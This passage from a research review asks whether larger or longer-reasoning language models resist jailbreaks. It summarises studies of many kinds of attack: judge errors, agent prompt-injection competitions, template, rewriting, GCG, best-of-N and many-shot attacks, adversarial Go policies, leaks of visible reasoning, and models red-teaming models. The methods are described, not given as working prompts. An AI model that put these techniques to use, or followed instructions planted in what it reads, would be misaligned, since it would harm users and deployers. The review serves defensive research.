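Niloy and Rahaman (2026) give an example of judge error in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their judges counted a reply as a refusal if it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase, and as a success for the attacker otherwise. Its list of phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals with curly ones and counted at least 49 refusals by Llama-3.1-8B as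 successes. That judge gave success rates of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for the older Llama-3-8B, while a language model that judged the content of the replies gave 18.4% and 17.2%.

Using the content judge, Niloy and Rahaman found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, with $p = 0.12$. They conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show this. With that sample, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so a fairly strong real trend could easily fail the test. The range of sizes was also narrow. Mistral-7B was by far the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 62.0%, twice that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

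The direction of the trend depends on what counts as harm. The content judge separated harmful replies that gave usable help from those that gave partial or heavily qualified help. The correlation of −0.64 includes both kinds, but the published rates give a correlation of about +0.32 when only usable help is counted. Such replies were rare, with three out of 250 for the smallest model and seven for the largest, so the reversal may be due to chance. But it fits the idea that incapable models produce vague or incomplete answers that some judges count as harmful and others do not.

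The content judge, Phi-4-14B, is the largest of the seven models under test, so it also judged its own replies. Niloy and Rahaman gave it only the first 500 characters of each reply and have not yet validated it against human labels.

### Differences that come with size

Even with better judging, these comparisons would still mix the effect of model size with other differences. In Pal's study, the models with fewer than 8 billion parameters ran on a free cloud GPU with their weights compressed to four bits, while the larger models ran on commercial services, which may add their own filters. Most of the small models generated text with some randomness, while the hosted models used each service's default settings. The larger models were often newer or had better safety training, and the small Llama models came from a different generation than the large one.

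Pal says the decisive check would be to run one model both locally and on a commercial service under the same conditions, which the study did not do, but another part of the study comes close. To test whether a request's apparent location affects jailbreaks, Pal sent templates to four models through servers in several cities, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model running on a commercial service. The jailbreaks' average success rate against it was about 48%, close to the 51% when it ran locally. The location test used only one of the two template collections, but the rate for DeepSeek-V3 was about 12% in both parts of the study, so the change of templates probably mattered little. How the models were run is therefore unlikely to explain why the 7-billion-parameter model failed four times as often as the 72-billion-parameter one. Differences in safety training remain a possible explanation.

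Two exceptions show that much besides size affects robustness. Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, but templates worked on it half as often as on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and failed on 41.0% of the requests in templates, more than twice the rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token and was the oldest model in the comparison, and either fact could explain the result. The first is doubtful as a general explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 also uses only part of its network at a time and was among the most robust models.

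Subtracting confused replies leaves Phi-3.5-mini with a rate of 16.2%, compared with 36.4% to 43.6% for the other small models. Its advantage therefore seems less fragile than Pal suggests in arguing that it depends on how one treats those replies. Phi-3.5-mini was the only local model that always chose the most likely next word, which may have helped it. Still, its rate came close to the 15.3% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a model does not seem to need tens of billions of parameters to resist these templates that well.

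To look for a reason, Pal compared the activations that accompany refusal and compliance. When the requests came in templates, the two remained clearly distinct in Phi-3.5-mini but nearly merged in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Because the comparison covers only these two models, and Phi-3.5-mini is almost eight times as large, it cannot show whether size or training made the difference.

### AI agents and paid attackers

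The attacks in Pal's study were fixed in advance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much harder test, a public competition in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, language models that can use tools such as databases or email. The agents ran on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

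The organizers set up 44 scenarios, each with rules for the agent and a behavior for the attacker to elicit. In one, an agent working as a medical clerk has access to the records of 100 patients but may discuss only the current user's, and the attacker has to obtain someone else's. Participants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, such as a log file. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 produced a violation. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%. Every model failed at least once on every type of behavior the attackers tried to elicit.

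The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. With one attempt per behavior, the attacks made the models break their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviors.

More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but the relationship was weak. The organizers measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. According to a summary of Davies's *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, these scores had an $R^2$ of 0.097 with jailbreak resistance. Capability therefore accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance between models, a correlation of about 0.31. With only roughly 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.7, so the competition does not rule out a moderate benefit from capability.

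Comparisons between individual models are evidence against a large robustness benefit from size. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scores much better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. The smaller models o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was among the models most vulnerable to attacks first found on other models. Most of the companies do not publish parameter counts, so there are only a few such cases to show the effect of size itself.

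Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% on Llama 3.3. Because of these shared weaknesses, the 22 models are not 22 independent tests of whether size helps.

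### Capability or effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models before and after release. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed harmful help across many requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. The testers found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards they examined, but some systems had become much harder to break. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other.

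In the talk, Davies says the testers broke the earlier model in about ten minutes with an already public attack, while the later one took them more than seven hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work by the companies, such as extra training against jailbreaks and separate classifiers that check the conversation for harmful content. Davies sees no evidence that the main cause was greater capability, which some researchers had expected would let models understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them reliably.

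Differences within a single model are better evidence of the effect of defenses than a comparison of two models. The later of two models may also be more capable, so the comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, where the companies had concentrated their defenses, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The model's parameters and general capability were the same in both cases, yet the time differed by a factor of 30.

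Pal's results show a weaker pattern of the same kind. For ten of the twelve models, templates worked more often on requests about cybercrime and fraud than on those about misinformation or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama failed on 21.4% of the cybercrime requests and 10.2% of the CBRN requests. Safety training may cover some topics more thoroughly than others, but the gap could also arise because some requests look more obviously harmful or because the judge handles some topics better.

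Safeguards also differ between companies, with testers taking about half an hour to break the latest models from some providers and about five hours for others. Davies saw much less progress for models with downloadable weights, since attackers can retrain them to remove their safeguards. A larger size does not protect such models from an attacker with enough computation to run and modify them.

Davies acknowledges that the time to a successful attack is a rough measure of robustness. It depends on the testers' skill and on what they already know. A separate classifier can also make a product harder to attack without making the underlying model more robust. When a large model takes longer to jailbreak than a small one, that may be because the company that could afford to train it also spent more on its defenses.

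### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go avoids several of these problems. The rules determine who won, so no judge has to decide what counts as harm, and the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

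Human amateurs could beat the opponent, so it did not win by being better at Go. In its most effective strategy, it leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds that group. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. A strong human player can learn this strategy and use it to beat KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses for a Go program: training it on positions constructed to show the weakness, training it repeatedly against new adversarial opponents, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat all three defended programs. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring strategy.

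A Go program should be easier to defend than a chatbot, since the attacker can only make legal moves and the defender can practice against unlimited opponents. Even so, superhuman skill did not make the programs robust, and neither did the forms of adversarial training tested. The experiments did not vary network size systematically, so they don't show whether a much larger network with the same training would recognize the threatened ring of stones.

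## Computation spent by attacker and defender on each query

Most jailbreak success rates are measured over a fixed number of attempts. If one model complies at the first attempt and another only at the tenth, the success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that this hides a tenfold difference in the attacker's effort. A fixed attack strength can also make a large model look safer than it is, because the attack may fail only for lack of computation. In computer security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor. Increasing a model's size can raise its work factor without making an attack less likely to succeed eventually.

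### The price of a successful attack

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by the total computation each one used. They fitted the attacks' progress with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. A simple version is

$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right),$$

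where $C$ is the attacker's computation, $S_{\max}$ is the highest success the attack can reach, and $C_0$ sets how much computation it takes to get close to that ceiling.

Suppose an attack's success rate has a ceiling of 80% on two models, but the larger model takes ten times as much computation to run, so $C_0$ is 1 for the small model and 10 for the large one. With a compute budget of 2, the attack succeeds 69% of the time on the small model and 15% on the large one. With a budget of 50, it succeeds about 80% of the time on both. Only a lower ceiling would show that the large model resists attackers who have enough computation to continue.

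One attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5 chat models uses another language model to rewrite the harmful request after each refusal. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 99% of requests at 0.5 billion parameters and 97% at both 3 and 7 billion. The computation needed to reach 50% success rose by a factor of 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20 for GCG. Each GCG step takes as much computation as running the target about 130 times on the prompt, so the computation GCG needs depends heavily on the target's size. The rewriting attack runs the target once per attempt, and the rewriting model stays the same size.

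An attacker can also use less computation by optimizing the attack on a smaller model than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them against Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, and further optimization on the small model did not raise that rate much.

Wang and co-authors found that prompt-rewriting attacks generally used computation more efficiently than optimization-based attacks, and made more progress when both started from the same state. Rewritten prompts also combined high success with high stealth. A sensible attacker would therefore often not choose optimization-based attacks, whose computation depends most on model size.

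The computation an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's goal. Wang and co-authors found misinformation easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, whereas Pal's templates worked more often on cybercrime and fraud. A single work factor for a model can therefore be as misleading as a single success rate.

### How small chances add up

An attacker with a cheap method can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

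$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. This assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but a model may answer some harmful requests often and others almost never.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, took these differences into account. Let $P$ be the probability that a model's reply to a given request is safe. The share of requests that still have no unsafe reply after $k$ attempts is the average of $P^k$. For large $k$, this average depends mainly on the requests the model handles most safely, and under a mild assumption about them it behaves like

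$$C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the remaining safe share shrinks only as a power of $k$. If even the safest requests have some minimum chance of failure, $\mu$ is positive and the share shrinks exponentially. The exponent $\nu$ is smaller when more requests are close to the safest level.

The table shows how much this matters. In the second column, every request has a 1% chance of an unsafe reply. In the third, the chance still averages 1% but varies between requests, and is close to zero for many of them ($\nu = 0.5$). The fourth column adds an independent 1% chance of failure to every request in the third.

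| Attempts | Same chance | Varying chances | Varying chances, minimum 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 79.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93.0% | over 99.9% |

The second and third columns are identical after one attempt per request, so a test that stopped there would show no difference between the two models. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on almost every request against one model but has still failed on more than a fifth against the other.

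Halder and co-authors sampled replies from Llama and OLMo chat models, first with plain harmful requests and then with adversarial text added. Attack success grew polynomially with the number of samples for the plain requests, but the added text could make the growth exponential, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed close to polynomial even with the added text.

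To explain the change, they built a simplified model of text generation in which possible replies form clusters, some of them unsafe. Adversarial text shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request at least some minimum chance of failure. If larger models reliably prevented the strong shift, size would protect against persistent attackers. But the two models they compare differ in training as well as capability, so the comparison cannot show that size explains the difference between them.

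In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that when an attacker repeatedly varied a prompt, for example by changing the background of an image or the pitch of a recording, success followed a power law in the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted such laws to results for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did not follow one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used about 10,000 attempts per prompt on mid-sized open models, enough to succeed on most prompts, and found no fixed power law. Forecasts based on the first few attempts are therefore risky, because if the true curve has an exponential part, a power law fitted to its beginning will make a model look safer than it is.

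### Reasoning for longer

Defenders can also use more computation on each query. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the defender can let it write more of them without changing its parameters. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They did no adversarial training on the tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

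In many of the tests, the prompt contained a sum, a multiplication or a harder mathematics problem, along with a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior. Another used a language model that learned from its failures and had up to 25 attempts.

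Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a fixed attack, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model used a web page containing planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED" to answer questions. Robustness also rose almost steadily with longer reasoning on a set of 35 known jailbreaks combined with 60 harmful requests.

Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers tried these prompts at the other levels. The last column of the table comes from the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that every attempt at a given level is equally likely to succeed.

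| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Prompts from other levels that worked | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 36% | 99% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% | 95% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 21% | 96% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% | 96% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 19% | 90% |

The highest level doubled the attackers' work, but a person willing to make 50 attempts would still usually succeed. The averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes, and there was no clear gain between levels 2 and 4. These results are much weaker than those on arithmetic.

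Zaremba and co-authors think the difference lies in how clear the rules are. The arithmetic tests always have a clear right answer, but rules about harmful content leave gaps, so an attacker can rephrase a request until a helpful answer may no longer break them. In one example, the model refused to explain how to plagiarize without getting caught, but described in general terms how people had done so in the past. The automatic judge counted this as a success for the attacker, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in the reply. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule but cannot settle what an unclear rule forbids, and it made little difference when a language model searched for such rephrasings.

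There were other exceptions:

- On some tasks, attack success first rose with reasoning time. Multiplying the correct answer by seven takes some computation, so a model with very little of it could not do what the attacker wanted.
- Attackers who could insert arbitrary vectors into the model in place of words soon succeeded almost every time. Longer reasoning helped more when the researchers limited the size of these vectors.
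- A prompt that told the model to think less made attacks more effective, especially on o1-mini, the smaller model.
- When the model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given setting, attacks succeeded more often than average. Zaremba and co-authors suspect that it had become stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause.

This evidence concerns computation per query and is of little use for judging the effect of parameter count, because each comparison used the same model throughout. Zaremba and co-authors contrast their results with earlier work by Ren and colleagues, who found that models with more pretraining computation tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks. Longer reasoning requires extra computation from the defender on every query, including harmless ones, unlike adversarial training, the defense Howe and colleagues used when they measured offense-defense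 slopes.

### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides the reasoning of its o1 models from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without that protection. They tested 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model stopped reasoning early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

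When only the final answers were visible, longer reasoning again helped on tasks with clear rules. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. It kept a secret key safe in about 60% of attacks at the shorter limit and 80% at the longer one. Robustness to plainly harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every limit. The benefit of reasoning and its weakness on harmful requests therefore both extend beyond OpenAI's models.

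When the researchers checked the reasoning itself for secrets, harmful material or signs of following planted instructions, the results reversed and longer reasoning reduced robustness. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

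Some decline is unavoidable with this measure, because extending a text adds tokens without removing any. If each token has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something it should not, the chance of a leak within $L$ tokens is at least $1-(1-p)^L$, the same formula as for repeated attempts. If the chance per token is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. A long chain of reasoning can give the attacker thousands of small chances in a single query.

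The risk from visible reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret key or harmful instructions can take them directly from the reasoning. But an attacker who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change the model's final answer or actions, so a passing mention of those instructions in the reasoning may do no harm.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu, Xiang and co-authors simulated this by telling models that they could call external programs while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided all unsafe calls at a limit of 100 tokens but only about 87% at 8,000. Because no real tools were involved, this evidence is preliminary. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

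### Reasoning about altered images

The benefit of reasoning was also limited when the attacker altered an image. In Zaremba and co-authors' tests, a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of attacked photographs with little reasoning and 39% with the most reasoning tested. The attacker had designed the changes for other models, so this was a fairly weak attack.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a model has to understand an attacked input before reasoning about it can help. They predicted that extra computation would help models with adversarial training more. To test this, they asked several vision-language models to choose the right label for the same photographs, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning.

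| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked images, immediate answer | Attacked images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | none | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | none | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the smaller models from 30, so their accuracies are not comparable. The gain from reasoning is more useful, and it was statistically significant only for the two models with adversarial training. Llama gained almost nothing despite its 90 billion parameters.

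The models differ less on the photographs than the significance tests suggest. There were only 200 photographs, McDonald and co-authors used a strict threshold, and the LLaVA model with no adversarial training gained 6.5 points, not far below the light model's 9.5. The difference was clearer under a stronger attack that used gradients from the target itself. The prompt asked about an object's color, shape or texture and supplied a text description to trust if the image disagreed. Repeating that description gave the model more text to process that contradicted the attacked image. Under a very loose limit of 64/255 on the change to each pixel value, five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the one with the most.

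When McDonald and co-authors reduced the limit to 16/255, the lightly trained model benefited too, and its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. The model had been trained on much smaller changes, which fits the idea that extra computation helps when attacked images are not too different from those seen in training. In a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model they also tested, thousands of tokens of reasoning improved robustness significantly only after brief adversarial training of the image encoder. Neither size nor reasoning time replaced adversarial training, although reasoning made that training more useful.

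### Learning the attacker's examples

Attackers can exploit some abilities that come with size, such as learning from examples in the prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request, and the model continues the pattern by complying.

Anil and colleagues found that the attack followed a power law in the number of examples $n$. If $q$ is the probability of the harmful reply, then

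$$-\ln q \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the reply has a probability $q$ of 1.8% after 16 examples, so that $-\ln q = 4$. With 256 examples, $-\ln q$ falls to 1 and the probability rises to 37%. The attack was often more effective on larger models, which tend to learn more quickly from examples. A longer context window also helps the attacker because it can hold more examples.

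*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. But size does not make this weakness inevitable. In Zaremba and co-authors' tests, many-shot prompts worked on fewer than 5% of harmful requests to the o1 models, though on up to 25% when the requests were in the past tense. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defense that also relies on the model's ability to learn from examples. Adding one example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt substantially reduced attack success and required little extra computation.

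### Stronger models as attackers

Larger models can also write better attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of models, with one model trying to jailbreak the other in the way a human tester would. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped once the target was more capable than the attacker. The results followed an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

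$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants with $b$ positive. Some early Llama models did not fit the pattern.

On this curve, making the target more capable reduces attack success if the attacker stays the same. If both improve equally, $\delta$ does not change and neither does the predicted success rate. A model that resists today's attackers can become easier to break after release, without any change to its parameters, when someone publishes a stronger model that can attack it.

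Human attackers do not improve as fast as models, so the curve suggests that they will find new models increasingly hard to jailbreak. The evidence from people is less encouraging so far, since capability explained little of the models' resistance in the competition to attack AI agents. Human attackers can also use capable models to help them, which would narrow the gap between them and the models they attack.
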